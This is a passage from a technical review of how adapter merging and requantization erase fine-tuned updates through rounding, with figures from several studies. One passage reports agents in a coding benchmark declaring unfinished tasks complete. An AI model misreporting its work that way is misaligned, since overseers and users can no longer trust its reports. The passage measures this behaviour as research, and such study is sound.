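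The DPO page also described a problem with merging the adapter between supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The merge produces a 16-bit base, which developers must quantize again to continue with QLoRA, so the second stage starts from weights that differ from those at the end of the first. Hugging Face suggested skipping the merge and loading the first adapter twice, with one copy frozen as the reference. This leaves the 4-bit base unchanged.

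Some merging mistakes at least produce an error message. In the forum thread on dequantizing, a user took the base model out of the training program without removing the adapter, dequantized it, and then tried to merge. The merge failed because the 4-bit data PEFT needed no longer existed. The user traced the problem to the leftover adapter, which PEFT's `unload()` command removes. For models quantized with the torchao library, Hugging Face's quantization guide warns that merging works correctly only with LoRA and one 8-bit setting. Other combinations will probably raise an error, and if they don't, the results will still be wrong. Adapters can't be merged into models that use AQLM, a format that encodes groups of weights together, so they have to stay in a separate file.

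Anyone with the adapter can check which base was used to make a merged 16-bit file. Subtracting D from the merged weights leaves either Ŵ or W, apart from small rounding errors. In Ŵ, each NF4 block of 64 weights clusters around at most sixteen values, whereas the original weights in W are spread much more evenly.

### Moving adapters to a more precise base

The best measurements of this choice come from Kanda and Hatano (2025), in *量子化 bit 幅の異なる基盤モデルに対する Adapter の転移性を活用した Low-Rank Adaptation*, a Japanese conference paper. They trained adapters on a quantized base, then replaced the base with a more precise version without changing the adapter. They call this Post-LoRA Restoration, and an English workshop paper, *Post-LoRA Restoration* (2025), presents the same idea. They tried this because training a model takes more memory than running it, so a developer who could only train on a 4-bit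 base may have enough memory to run the 16-bit one.

Kanda and Hatano experimented with Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on two tasks, GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and SQL Create Context, which asks for a database query that answers a question. A SQL answer counted as correct only if it contained the exact reference query. They attached rank-16 adapters to the four attention matrices, trained for eight epochs, and kept the checkpoint from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. For 8-bit and 4-bit bases, they rounded each weight to the nearest available value. For 3-bit and 2-bit bases, they used GPTQ, which uses sample inputs to correct for rounding errors.

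The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "As trained" means the adapter on the quantized base it was trained on, and "original base" means the same adapter on the 16-bit weights, which corresponds to W + D.

| Task and model | 16-bit LoRA | 4-bit, as trained | 4-bit adapter, original base | 3-bit, as trained | 3-bit adapter, original base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1B | 21.60 | 17.43 | 16.60 | 11.22 | 16.52 |
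| GSM8K, 3B | 42.91 | 39.80 | 37.90 | 29.56 | 37.30 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 59.66 | 54.43 | 57.08 | 50.34 | 59.59 |
| SQL, 1B | 69.21 | 35.66 | 31.56 | 23.50 | 37.18 |
| SQL, 3B | 72.30 | 83.60 | 80.41 | 66.52 | 74.83 |
| SQL, 8B | 84.96 | 82.46 | 84.43 | 48.91 | 80.33 |

For adapters trained at 4 bits, merging into the original weights instead of the dequantized ones improved both 8B results but worsened all four results at 1B and 3B. GSM8K has only about 1,300 test questions, so a difference of one or two points there could be chance. The SQL test set has nearly 8,000, so the drops of three and four points there are unlikely to be chance.

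Kanda and Hatano suspect that the smaller models' adapters had overfitted to the rounding errors of the 4-bit base. In the notation above, this would mean C was large enough that losing the match lowered the scores more than removing E raised them. They blame simple rounding, which leaves larger errors than GPTQ does at the same precision. The scores fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the experiment didn't measure how much of the error the adapters had cancelled.

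At 3 bits, using the original base weights improved all six results and brought the 8B model within 0.1 points of ordinary LoRA on GSM8K. The 3-bit base had clearly lost more ability than the 4-bit one, so removing its quantization errors helped more. The gains were proportionally larger still at 2 bits, which is where the paper's headline figure of a twelvefold improvement comes from. But training had largely failed at 2 bits, and the original weights raised the average score only from 3% to 21%, compared with 58% for 16-bit LoRA.

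Each adapter came from a single training run, and the runs seem noisy, since the 3B model scored 11 points higher on the SQL task after 4-bit training than after 16-bit training. Another run might produce an adapter that transfers better or worse, but this doesn't invalidate the comparison between bases, which uses the same adapter on both.

In *A Study on Low-Rank Adaptation Fine-Tuning under Limited Computational Resources*, Hatano (2025) repeated the 4-bit and 8-bit tests with GPTQ, which Kanda and Hatano had said they needed to do. With GPTQ at every precision, restoring a more precise base improved accuracy in almost all cases, and adapters trained on 4-bit and 3-bit bases came close to ordinary LoRA on the 16-bit weights. The exception was 8-bit training, where the original base did worse. Hatano suggests that the 8-bit base was the better model in this experiment, perhaps because mild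 rounding helped prevent overfitting.

The follow-up supports the idea that the quantizer affects how well an adapter transfers, although it also used longer training and a slightly newer 8B model. The first experiment may be the better guide for standard QLoRA, because NF4 also rounds each weight to the nearest level without correcting for the effect on outputs. The 4-bit results with plain rounding were mixed.

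### Perplexity figures and user reports

Marie's tests measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A commenter on ChrisHayduk's script quotes two of the results. The merged model had a perplexity of 3.74 in float16 and 5.25 when Marie loaded it in NF4 again, an increase of 40%. This suggests that rounding a merged model to 4 bits can make its predictions worse. The figures cannot be used to choose between Ŵ + D and W + D, since both come from the same merged model.

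Users disagree about which merge works better. An early user of the script thought its outputs were slightly worse than those of the "standard" method, but wasn't confident. ChrisHayduk had seen better results with LLaMA 2 models at 7B and 13B, and had heard of problems with a 34B code model. Neither gave scores.

antony-pk makes a more detailed complaint in *Efficiency low after adding the adapter_model.safetensors with base model*. This user trained an adapter on a 4-bit base to write database queries and measured 95% accuracy straight after training. After the user merged the adapter with the full-precision base, the model followed instructions poorly. Losing the match between D and E could cause this, but so could a change in the prompt format or the loading code, which the post doesn't rule out.

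In an April 2026 test described in the forum thread *CPU offloading error scenario*, a user compared the outputs of a medical QLoRA adapter for a small Gemma 4 model before and after merging, using three prompts. After a direct merge into the 4-bit base, none of the outputs matched those of the unmerged adapter. One was identical to the base model's output, and the other two differed from both. When the user loaded the base in bfloat16 instead, the merged and unmerged outputs matched on all three prompts.

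The user recommends reloading the base in 16 bits and merging there. However, the second comparison used W + D on both sides, once with the adapter separate and once with it merged. It shows that a 16-bit merge can preserve the outputs of a 16-bit model with a separate adapter, but not that W + D behaves like the 4-bit model on which the adapter was trained. The test did not include Ŵ + D in 16 bits.

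### Refusal after the two merges

No published study seems to have measured refusal on both 16-bit merges of the same adapter. Kanda and Hatano tested arithmetic and database queries, and the user reports contain no refusal rates.

The DPO notation gives some idea of what to expect. Let ℓ(V) again be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a harmful reply in a model with weights V. If the quantization error is small enough for a linear approximation,

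ℓ(W + D) ≈ ℓ(Ŵ + D) − Σ gᵢEᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of ℓ with respect to weight i in the trained model, and the sum runs over all quantized weights. The gradients depend on the prompt, so removing the same E can make a refusal more likely for one request and less likely for another. The outcome would change most easily for requests with ℓ close to zero. The overall refusal rate could therefore stay the same while individual outcomes change in both directions.

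For this reason, a comparison should report both the refusal rate and label churn, the share of prompts whose judged outcome differs between two builds. It should also include harmless prompts, because removing E could change over-refusal too. Without any further training, a researcher could run the same prompts through the 4-bit model with its adapter, through Ŵ + D and through W + D, always choosing the most probable next token so that random sampling adds no differences. Any change between the first two models would come from 16-bit rounding or the serving software, and any further change in W + D would come from removing the quantization error.

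## When an update is smaller than the rounding step

Merging ends with rounding, because the sum of a base weight and its update rarely equals a value that the format can store. Whether the update changes the stored weight depends on its size and on where the base weight was relative to the storable values. A small update has no effect if the base weight already equals a storable value. If the base weight lies between two storable values, a small update usually has no effect either, but it occasionally moves the stored weight to the next value, a much larger change than the update itself.

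### On-grid weights

A weight is on-grid if the target format can store its exact value. If a model was released in bfloat16, its original weights are on-grid when a developer merges an adapter into them and saves the result in bfloat16. Dequantized 4-bit weights are on-grid when the software rounds the merged sum back to the same 4-bit levels.

Let w be an on-grid weight and h the rounding step around it. The neighbouring storable values are w − h and w + h, and the midpoints are w − h/2 and w + h/2. Rounding to the nearest value turns every number between these midpoints into w. An update d therefore changes the stored weight only if

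|d| ≥ h/2

An update smaller than half a step leaves the stored weight unchanged. An update just over half a step moves the weight by a whole step, which is almost twice the update. An update of exactly half a step is a tie, and the usual rule picks the value whose last bit is zero.

Bfloat16 has 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so half a step is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, states that updates below 1/512 of a weight always vanish, and updates up to 1/256 vanish for some weights. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured median absolute weights between 0.0098 and 0.0177 in five models with up to 7 billion weights. A weight of 0.012, in that range, moves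 only if its update reaches about 0.00003.

The update in the running example, D = +0.0004, passes this test. Around Ŵ = 0.03379 the bfloat16 step is 0.00024, so the update is about 1.6 steps. The bfloat16 value nearest to Ŵ is 0.03369, and the merge stores 0.03418, two steps higher. Around the original weight W = 0.0300 the step is half as large, so the same update is 3.3 steps.

In NF4 it falls far short. With a block scale of 0.10, the level above 0.03379 is 0.04407, and the midpoint between them is 0.03893. Since Ŵ + D is only 0.03419, rounding to NF4 gives 0.03379 again. The update would have to be about thirteen times larger to move this weight up. Other weights in the block are hardly easier to move. The narrowest gap between levels, from 0 to 0.00796, still requires an update of 0.00398. (This assumes that the block's largest weight stays the same. If the merge changes it, all the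 nonzero levels in the block shift slightly.)

### The steps of common formats

FP8 usually means the E4M3 format, which has four exponent bits and three fraction bits. Bfloat16 has seven fraction bits, so the FP8 step is 16 times larger for a weight of the same size. The 4-bit floating-point format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign (*AFPQ*, 2023). NVFP4 multiplies these values by its block scale.

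The table gives the smallest upward update that moves an on-grid weight near 0.034.

| Format | Update needed | Effect of +0.0004 |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 0.000015 | Weight moves |
| bfloat16 | 0.00012 | Weight moves |
| FP8 (E4M3), scale of 1 | 0.0020 | None |
| NF4, largest weight in block 0.10 | 0.0051 | None |
| NVFP4, largest weight in block 0.10 | 0.0083 | None |

In bfloat16 and FP8, the rounding step is smaller for smaller weights, so an update too small to change a large weight can still change a small one. This helps little in the 4-bit formats, because the largest weight in a block sets the scale for all the others. Miahi and Belilovsky put the threshold at roughly 1/256 of the weight for bfloat16, 1/16 for FP8 and 1/4 for MXFP4. They derived the FP8 and MXFP4 figures from the formats and did not measure them, and they note that the relative threshold is even higher for small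 weights in an MXFP4 block.

### Rounding during training and rounding at the merge

The half-step rule can be observed directly in reinforcement learning, because the software rounds the weights after every training step. The optimizer keeps 32-bit weights and exports a bfloat16 copy, which generates the responses that the model learns from. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found that only 0.4–0.5% of the exported weights of a 1.7B model changed per step. In their test on 64 logic puzzles, one optimizer step raised the share of correct answers from 0.17 to 0.84 when the exported copy was in 32 bits. With ordinary rounding to bfloat16, the share was only 0.19 after three steps.

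When training keeps 32-bit weights, rounding loses small updates only temporarily, because those weights accumulate the updates until their sum crosses a rounding midpoint. A merge rounds only once, after training. By then the adapter matrices A and B have accumulated the whole run, so the threshold applies to the total update D, which is much larger than the change from one training step. But any part of D smaller than half a rounding step is permanently lost from the merged model.

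Updates can also vanish inside the adapter during training if the software stores A and B in bfloat16 and keeps no 32-bit copy. Singh studied this problem in models that control robots. Adapter learning rates are usually 0.0002 to 0.0005, and updates of that size survive rounding. At a tenth of the usual rate, Singh estimates that such an update would leave 28% of the weights in one released adapter unchanged. Hugging Face suggests an even lower rate for DPO, 0.000005, and an update of that size cannot change any bfloat16 number above about 0.002. Developers who run preference training at such rates should therefore keep the adapter in 32 bits. The problem may not show in the training loss. In Singh's full fine-tuning runs at the default rate, the final losses were close with and without a 32-bit copy, but one robot model succeeded on 69.5% of tasks with the copy and 55.2% when all its trainable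 weights were in bfloat16.

### Weights that lie between storable values

The original weights W are generally not on the NF4 grid, so the half-step rule doesn't apply when a developer merges an adapter into W and then quantizes the sum.

Suppose that the storable values are evenly spaced, h apart. The boundaries at which rounding switches from one value to the next are then also h apart. Let x be the distance from a weight up to the next boundary, and let d be a positive update smaller than h. The update changes the stored value only if it is larger than x. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and h, this happens with probability d/h. The stored weight then moves by h, and otherwise it does not move. The average change is

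(d/h) × h + (1 − d/h) × 0 = d

The average change across weights equals the update d, however small d is. Each weight either moves by a full rounding step h or doesn't change, and the variance of the change is d(h − d). A lemma in *Quantized Compressive Sensing with RIP Matrices* (2018) proves the more general result that adding an offset drawn uniformly from one rounding step makes the rounded result correct on average.

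For example, a weight W = 0.0290 in the block with scale 0.10 is just below 0.02920, the boundary between the levels 0.02461 and 0.03379. Without the update, NF4 stores it as 0.02461. The update of +0.0004 raises it to 0.0294, which NF4 stores as 0.03379. The stored weight therefore moves by 0.00918, about 23 times the update. The running example, W = 0.0300, is already above the boundary, so NF4 stores it as 0.03379 with or without the update.

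If 23 weights were evenly spread between those two levels and each received the same update, about one would jump and the rest would stay. The total change would be roughly 23 × 0.0004, as it would be without rounding.

NF4's levels are not evenly spaced, and weights are not evenly spread between them, but the result still approximately holds. The average change is d times a sum over all boundaries between levels, where each term is the density of weights at the boundary times the gap between the two levels on either side. For normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 0.4 times the block scale, which is typical for blocks of 64, this sum is about 0.98, so the average update would shrink by only about 2%.

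The more fragile assumption is that a weight's update is independent of its position between levels. This is reasonable for an adapter trained on the original weights, but a QLoRA adapter may partly cancel the quantization error E, which is the distance between the weight and its NF4 level. The part of D that cancels E pushes W away from that level and towards the nearest boundary, so it changes the stored code more often than the formula predicts. If D cancelled the whole error in the running example, the merge would lower W from 0.0300 to 0.0262, and NF4 would store 0.02461 instead of 0.03379.

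### Why a coherent update can survive

A layer's output sums thousands of products of weights and inputs, so the average change across weights can matter more than the change to any one weight. Suppose an output depends on 4,096 inputs, each +1 or −1, and every weight has an update of 0.0004 whose sign matches its input. The updates then add 4,096 × 0.0004 = 1.64 to the output. If the weights are off-grid and the rounding levels are 0.00918 apart, the update makes about 180 weights round to a different level. The output still rises by 1.64 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.12.

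Low-rank adapters can produce this kind of alignment. Every row of BA is a mixture of the same r input patterns, so when an input matches one of those patterns, the contributions from many weights add up. For an unrelated input, the contributions mostly cancel, and the update would typically change the output by about 0.026, well below the rounding noise of 0.12.

Very small updates are harder to distinguish from rounding noise, even when they are coherent, because the signal shrinks in proportion to the update's size while the noise shrinks only with the square root of that size. At a hundredth of the size, the matching input produces a change of 0.016 with a standard deviation of 0.012.

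This averaging does not happen with on-grid weights. Each of the 4,096 updates of 0.0004 is less than half a step, so every weight rounds back to its original value and the output change is exactly zero. Averaging works for off-grid weights because their different starting positions act as a source of randomness.

Software can supply the randomness through stochastic rounding, which rounds a weight up with a probability equal to its fractional position between two storable values. As Gao and Gao explain, if an update d is smaller than the rounding step h, an on-grid weight moves with probability d/h, and its average change is d. The variance is at most h²/4. A merge with stochastic rounding would preserve the update on average, but it would also add random changes that were absent from training.

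### The retained fraction in a 120B model

The most detailed measurements of what a merge keeps come from Sandha and colleagues, who trained a rank-32 adapter for Nemotron-3.5, a 120B model from NVIDIA. The adapter was meant to correct specific mistakes in long coding tasks without changing anything else, so they kept it small on purpose. They define the retained fraction as

‖W′ − W‖ / ‖D‖

Here W′ is the merged weight after rounding, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all the adapted weights. They merged the same adapter into NVIDIA's bfloat16 release and into its quantized release, which stores some parts in FP8 and others in NVFP4. The base weights were on-grid in both cases.

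| Part of the model | Retained in the bfloat16 release | Retained in the quantized release |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 34% | 12% (FP8) |
| Input projections of the Mamba layers, which process sequences without attention | 32% | 8% (FP8) |
| Shared experts, feed-forward blocks that process every token | 37% | 0% (NVFP4) |
| All adapted weights | 34% | 7% |

In bfloat16, the median update was only 1.5% of a rounding step, and 2.6% of the updates reached half a step. Those few updates account for all of the third that was retained, partly because they were the largest and partly because rounding moved the weights by full steps. No stored code changed in the 4-bit experts, where even the 99.9th percentile of the updates was only 0.7% of the half step needed to change one.

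The retained fraction measures the size of the stored change but not its direction. Sandha and colleagues measured direction with the cosine similarity between the stored change and the trained update, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.26 in bfloat16 and between 0.11 and 0.14 in the FP8 parts. Multiplying the bfloat16 cosine by the retained fraction gives 0.26 × 0.34 ≈ 0.09, so about 9% of the trained update survived along its own direction. The stored change also differs from a weaker version of the update because which weights move depends partly on the local rounding step, which is unrelated to how much a weight matters for the trained behaviour.

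For off-grid weights, the retained fraction can exceed 1, so it can be misleading on its own. If each update is d and the levels are h apart, the stored change has a root-mean-square size of √(hd), so the retained fraction is √(h/d). For d = 0.0004 and h = 0.00918, that is 4.8. The cosine is √(d/h), or 0.21. Their product is 1, so the stored change contains the full update along its original direction, plus a lot of noise. A study of off-grid merges should therefore report the cosine too, and compare the quantized merged weights with the quantized base weights. Comparing them with W would mix in the existing quantization error.

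### Larger updates keep a larger share

The fraction of the update that survived merging grew during training. When Sandha and colleagues merged versions of the bfloat16 adapter from different points in training, it was 7% at step 5, 9% at step 10, 34% at step 100 (the version they released), and 38% at the end. The half-step rule predicts this, since a growing update carries more weights past their midpoints.

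These percentages do not carry over directly to a typical QLoRA adapter. The Nemotron update has a root-mean-square size of about 0.0000017 (its total size divided by the square root of the number of adapted weights), and the 0.0004 in the running example is more than 200 times larger. The peak learning rate was 0.0000006, about an eighth of what Hugging Face suggests for DPO with adapters and less than a three-hundredth of what it suggests for supervised fine-tuning. An adapter trained at those higher rates would probably lose a smaller share of its update in a bfloat16 merge. At the suggested rates, preference training would be more exposed to this loss than supervised fine-tuning.

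Experiments with full fine-tuning also show that the size of the update matters. Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026), in *Lost in the bf16 Cast*, studied ternary models, which store each weight as −1, 0 or +1 times a scale. Training adjusts a more precise value behind each weight, and the ternary value changes when the precise one crosses a threshold. The developers' own export tools round the precise values to bfloat16 before converting them to ternary. If training moves a value from just below the threshold to just above it, but by less than half a bfloat16 step, this rounding undoes the change.

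When the 1B model Falcon-E was trained at a very low learning rate, the rounding reverted 96.3% of the codes that training had changed from zero. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 58.8% to 0.8% when scoring required the trained answer format. Much of that drop came from the format, because accuracy fell only to 47.1% when the evaluators accepted the last number in each response. At the developer's recommended learning rate, which was 160 times higher, the rounding reverted 0.6% of the codes and the export did not detectably change accuracy. Sahai and colleagues chose the low rate to expose the effect, so the larger loss is not typical of these models.

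The training method may also matter. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared finished models with their starting points and found that reinforcement learning left a larger share of bfloat16 weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning did.

### Does the lost part matter for behaviour?

A model could lose most of an update and still behave as intended. To test this, Sandha and colleagues trained an ordinary adapter as a control for merge-aware training, their method of computing the loss on the rounded weights. Both adapters used the same data in the same order and the same learning rate, schedule, random seed and objective. The researchers merged both into the bfloat16 release at step 100.

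By the weight measurements, the two merges were nearly identical. Both retained 34% of the update with a cosine of 0.26, and the stored weights changed by the same amount relative to the base. Their benchmark scores differed:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Base, as NVIDIA reports it | 60.7 | 71.1 |
| Base, in the same test setup as the adapters | 63.3 | – |
| Ordinary adapter, merged | 63.5 | 70.5 |
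| Merge-aware adapter, merged | 69.1 | 72.3 |

Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that an agent completes on a command line, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 software repair tasks. The Terminal-Bench scores average three runs for the base model in the shared setup and four runs for each adapter.

The merged ordinary adapter scored 2.8 points above NVIDIA's figure for the base model, but only 0.2 points above the base model run in the same setup. The merge-aware adapter gained 8.4 and 5.8 points on the same two comparisons. The same-setup comparison is better because it removes differences in how the two teams ran the benchmark, and by that measure the merged ordinary adapter performed about the same as the base model.

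This is good evidence that a merged adapter can load and run normally while providing almost none of the intended benefit, but weaker evidence that weight rounding alone was responsible. Merge-aware training also imitated the serving engine's FP8 rounding in the attention layers, and the control did not. In tests on a smaller model, leaving that step out of training more than halved the adapter's gain at serving time. The paper gives no benchmark score for the ordinary adapter before merging, so it is unclear how much benefit merging could have removed. Each adapter came from a single training run.

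Some of the trained behaviour survived. A language-model judge found the agent repeating failed steps in 45% of the base model's attempts, 38% of the ordinary adapter's and 37% of the merge-aware adapter's. But the ordinary adapter declared unfinished tasks complete about as often as the base model. A merge can therefore preserve one part of what an adapter learned and lose another, and an overall score may not show this.

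*Sol-H3* (2026) tested how storing merged weights in a coarser format affected a video-generation model with an adapter. The merged model's predictions differed from the unmerged version's by a relative root-mean-square error of 35% when the merged weights were stored in bfloat16, and 6% when they were stored in 32 bits. Both tests did all the matrix multiplications in 32 bits, so the larger error came from storing the weights in bfloat16.

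In *DAQ*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on stylized dialogues, which is closer to alignment training, and quantized the result to FP8. The style score, which ranges from 0 to 2, rose from 0.215 in the base model to 1.709 after training. After quantization, it fell to 1.081 with one FP8 scale per block and 1.323 with one per channel. General ability scores hardly changed, so they would not have caught the loss.

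In an experiment by Yu and colleagues with one model and a toy dataset, reducing the rounding error removed more of the fine-tuned style. When they searched for the FP8 scales that brought the stored weights closest to the fine-tuned ones, the style score fell as low as 0.260, almost to the base model's level. DeepSeek had published the base model in FP8, and the team converted it to bfloat16 before fine-tuning. The scales with the smallest error probably match the original FP8 grid, where most of the small updates round away under the half-step rule. Choosing scales that preserved the sign of each weight's change brought the style score back up to as much as 1.761, even though the stored weights were then further from the fine-tuned ones.

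None of these studies measured refusal, and none used a QLoRA adapter.

### Serving the adapter without merging it

Keeping the adapter separate avoids rounding the merged weights, but the layer's outputs are still rounded. Sandha and colleagues say that their serving engine, which computes layers in bfloat16, multiplies the input by the base weights, rounds the result, adds the adapter's contribution and rounds again. The first rounding puts the base output on the bfloat16 grid, so the half-step rule applies to outputs as it does to merged weights. If the base output is 3.0, for example, an adapter contribution below 0.0078 is lost in the second rounding.

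On a smaller model from the same family, this reduced the adapter to between 0.4 and 0.5 times its trained strength. The effect should be weaker for adapters with larger updates, because more of their contributions exceed half a step.

The effect on a QLoRA adapter also depends on how the training software added the adapter's contribution to the base model's. If it rounded in the same order as the serving engine, the training loss already included the rounding error, and the adapter could adjust to it. If it added them in higher precision, the adapter would be weaker when served than in training, even with the same 4-bit base and adapter file. A refusal rate measured in the training software should therefore be checked again in the serving engine.

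## Quantizing the merged model again

Developers often quantize a merged model again to make it as small as the 4-bit base. How much of the adapter's update survives depends largely on whether the new format can store the base weights exactly. If it can, ordinary rounding mostly restores the base model as it was before fine-tuning. If the base weights fall between storable values, the update survives on average, but rounding adds new noise.

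### What the quantizer does to a merged matrix

Let V be the merged weights, either Ŵ + D or W + D. To store V in a 4-bit format, the software splits it into that format's blocks and computes a new scale and new codes for each block, much as it did for the original weights before training. It then discards V.

The stored weights differ from V by a new error, E′. The adapter was trained on a base with error E, and E′ generally differs from E because the blocks, the scales and the weights have changed.

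In the running example, Ŵ + D is 0.03419 and E was +0.00379. If the developer converts this weight to NVFP4 and the largest weight in its new block is 0.10, the nearest storable value is 0.03333, so E′ is −0.00086. If the largest weight is 0.07, the nearest storable value is 0.0350, so E′ is +0.00081. Neither value of E′ is related to E, the error that the adapter learned to work with.

The result also depends on the quantization software. In the *Scale-QLoRA* study, Li and colleagues converted one merged Llama model to NVFP4 in six ways, using five codebases, and no two results matched in every layer. The differences that affected accuracy lowered it by about one percentage point on the one task they tested.

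Whether a base is on-grid depends on the target format:

| Base weights | New format | On-grid? |
|---|---|---|
| Ŵ from NF4 | NF4 with the same blocks | Yes |
| Weights released in NVFP4 or MXFP4 | The same format | Yes |
| Ŵ from NF4 | NVFP4, or 4-bit integers | Generally not |
| Original 16-bit weights W | Any 4-bit format | Generally not |

In the first two cases, the base is on-grid but the merged weights are not, so some rounding is unavoidable. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that merged weights usually miss the NF4 grid even when NF4 could store the update by itself, because the sum of two NF4 values is usually not an NF4 value.

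When the software rounds Ŵ + D back to NF4, most weights, including the one in the example, return to their old codes, and E′ cancels D. The largest weight in each block is an exception because NF4 uses it as the block scale, so its update remains unless double quantization rounds it away. The new scale also changes the other 63 weights by the same proportion, whatever their own updates were.

### Merging into models released in 4 bits

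Li and colleagues measured the on-grid case on four models that their developers or NVIDIA had released in a 4-bit format. They trained ordinary rank-32 adapters on the 4-bit weights, dequantized the base, added the update, and quantized the sum back to the original format. They call this the naive merge.

Three of the tasks were classification. The model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories in Banking77, requests to an assistant into 150 in CLINC150, and news stories into four in AGNews. In the fourth task, Spider, the model writes a database query, which counts as correct if it returns the right result. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests. The naive merge rounds each weight to the nearest code.

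| Model and format | Task | Unadapted base | Adapter, unmerged | Naive merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, NVFP4 | Banking77 | 49.2 | 93.0 | 55.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NVFP4 | CLINC150 | 60.1 | 97.7 | 68.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NVFP4 | Spider | 62.4 | 70.4 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, NVFP4 | Banking77 | 69.6 | 92.8 | 69.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, MXFP4 | Banking77 | 73.9 | 91.7 | 90.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, MXFP4 | CLINC150 | 67.5 | 96.9 | 94.3 |
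| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MXFP4 | Banking77 | 60.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MXFP4 | Spider | 40.4 | 71.6 | 72.2 |

On Banking77, the merged Llama model lost 37 of the 44 points it had gained from training, and the Qwen model lost all of its gain. The losses were much smaller in MXFP4, where gpt-oss-120B lost between 0.8 and 2.6 points across all four tasks.

Most rows come from a single training run. Test-set sampling error is about one point on most of the classification tasks, so chance can't explain the NVFP4 losses. Spider is noisier, since two identical runs differed by almost two points.

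### Why the closest stored weights are the unadapted ones

Li and colleagues argue that the NVFP4 losses arise because the quantizer optimizes the wrong objective, and does so well, rather than because quantization noise drowns out a small update. A typical quantizer minimizes the distance between the stored weights and the merged weights, and the closest storable weights are usually those of the unadapted base.

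Take one block of the merged weights, Ŵ + D. The quantizer can always return the base block Ŵ, which gives a squared error of ‖D‖². Let Q be any other storable block. The base is at least as close to the merged block as Q when

D · (Q − Ŵ) ≤ ½‖Q − Ŵ‖²

The dot means multiplying the two blocks entry by entry and summing the products. The condition always holds if the length of D is at most half the distance from Ŵ to the nearest other storable block.

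This is the half-step rule applied to a whole block instead of one weight. The difference matters because a quantizer can change the scale and the codes together. In an example from the paper, a block has weights (4, 1), a scale of 1 and an update of (−0.475, −0.2375). Each part of the update is too small to move its weight under the half-step rule. But a scale of 0.5 lets the quantizer store (3, 0.75), which is slightly closer to the merged block than (4, 1) is, with a squared error of 0.276 instead of 0.282.

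Such cases need updates close to the threshold, but real updates were far smaller. In 16 matrices of the Llama model, the median update was 1.8% of the distance to the nearest midpoint. After rounding to the nearest code, the stored change was only 1.0% of the size of the adapter update.

Li and colleagues also checked the condition directly by trying every storable scale for 140,000 blocks of the Llama model. The unadapted block was the best reconstruction in 99.4% of them. The adapter in this test came from merge-aware training, so the figure is only indirect evidence about the 37-point loss, which occurred with an ordinary adapter. The figure also applies only if the software keeps the 32-bit constant that NVFP4 stores for each matrix. When the software recalculated it, 21% of the blocks had a better reconstruction than the unadapted block.

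Sandha and colleagues found that their merge changed none of the 4-bit codes. They estimated that their update would have to be about a hundred times larger before the codes began to change.

The loss of the weight update explains why most of the accuracy gain disappears in NVFP4, but not exactly how much. With only 1% of the update left, the merged Llama model should score almost the same as its base, yet it kept between 15% and 24% of the gain on the three classification tasks. Li and colleagues don't explain this. In one of their control tests, they requantized the unadapted NVFP4 model with a rule that rounds towards zero. This should leave on-grid weights unchanged, but the model's accuracy shifted by up to 5.7 points. The rule or the test software may also have changed the scales.

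### Why a better reconstruction can be a worse merge

If the unadapted base is the closest model to the merged one that the quantized format can store, a quantizer that finds closer weights should erase more of the training. Li and colleagues tested this with a quantizer that tries many scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. On gpt-oss-120B, AGNews accuracy fell to 75.6% with this quantizer, close to the unadapted model's 74.0%. Simple rounding reconstructs the weights less accurately, but it lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points.

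Before testing DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Spider, they wrote down their prediction that the search would bring accuracy back to about the base model's level. A score above 60% would refute the idea. Accuracy was 38.4% with the search, compared with 40.4% for the base model and 72.2% with simple rounding.

The next table gives the share of the accuracy gain that each method kept, calculated as (merged − base) / (unmerged − base). This differs from the retained fraction, which compares weights. A negative value means the merged model did worse than the base.

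| Model and task | Nearest code | Scale search | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Banking77 | 15% | 13% | 13% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AGNews | 24% | 24% | 24% | 91% |
| Qwen3-30B, CLINC150 | 15% | 15% | 20% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, AGNews | 86% | 9% | 86% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-120B, CLINC150 | 91% | 6% | 90% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AGNews | 94% | −5% | 81% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Spider | 102% | −6% | 96% | 102% |

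The FP8 experiment by Yu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The scale search that erased most of the trained style also reduced the distance to the fine-tuned weights by 41%. In their example, a base weight of 5.0 receives an update of 0.3. Rounding 5.3 to 5 erases the update and gives a squared error of 0.09. Rounding it to 6 would preserve the update's direction but give a squared error of 0.49, so a quantizer that minimizes the error rounds to 5.

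Reconstruction error does not reliably predict how much accuracy a merge will lose. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one quantizer had almost the same reconstruction error on AGNews and CLINC150, but accuracy fell 14 points on AGNews and not at all on CLINC150.

### Why power-of-two scales are an exception

In MXFP4, simple rounding keeps most of the gain because it often does not produce the closest weights. The format stores each block's scale as a power of two. The standard rule divides the block's largest weight by 6, the largest value a code can represent, and rounds the result up to the next power of two.

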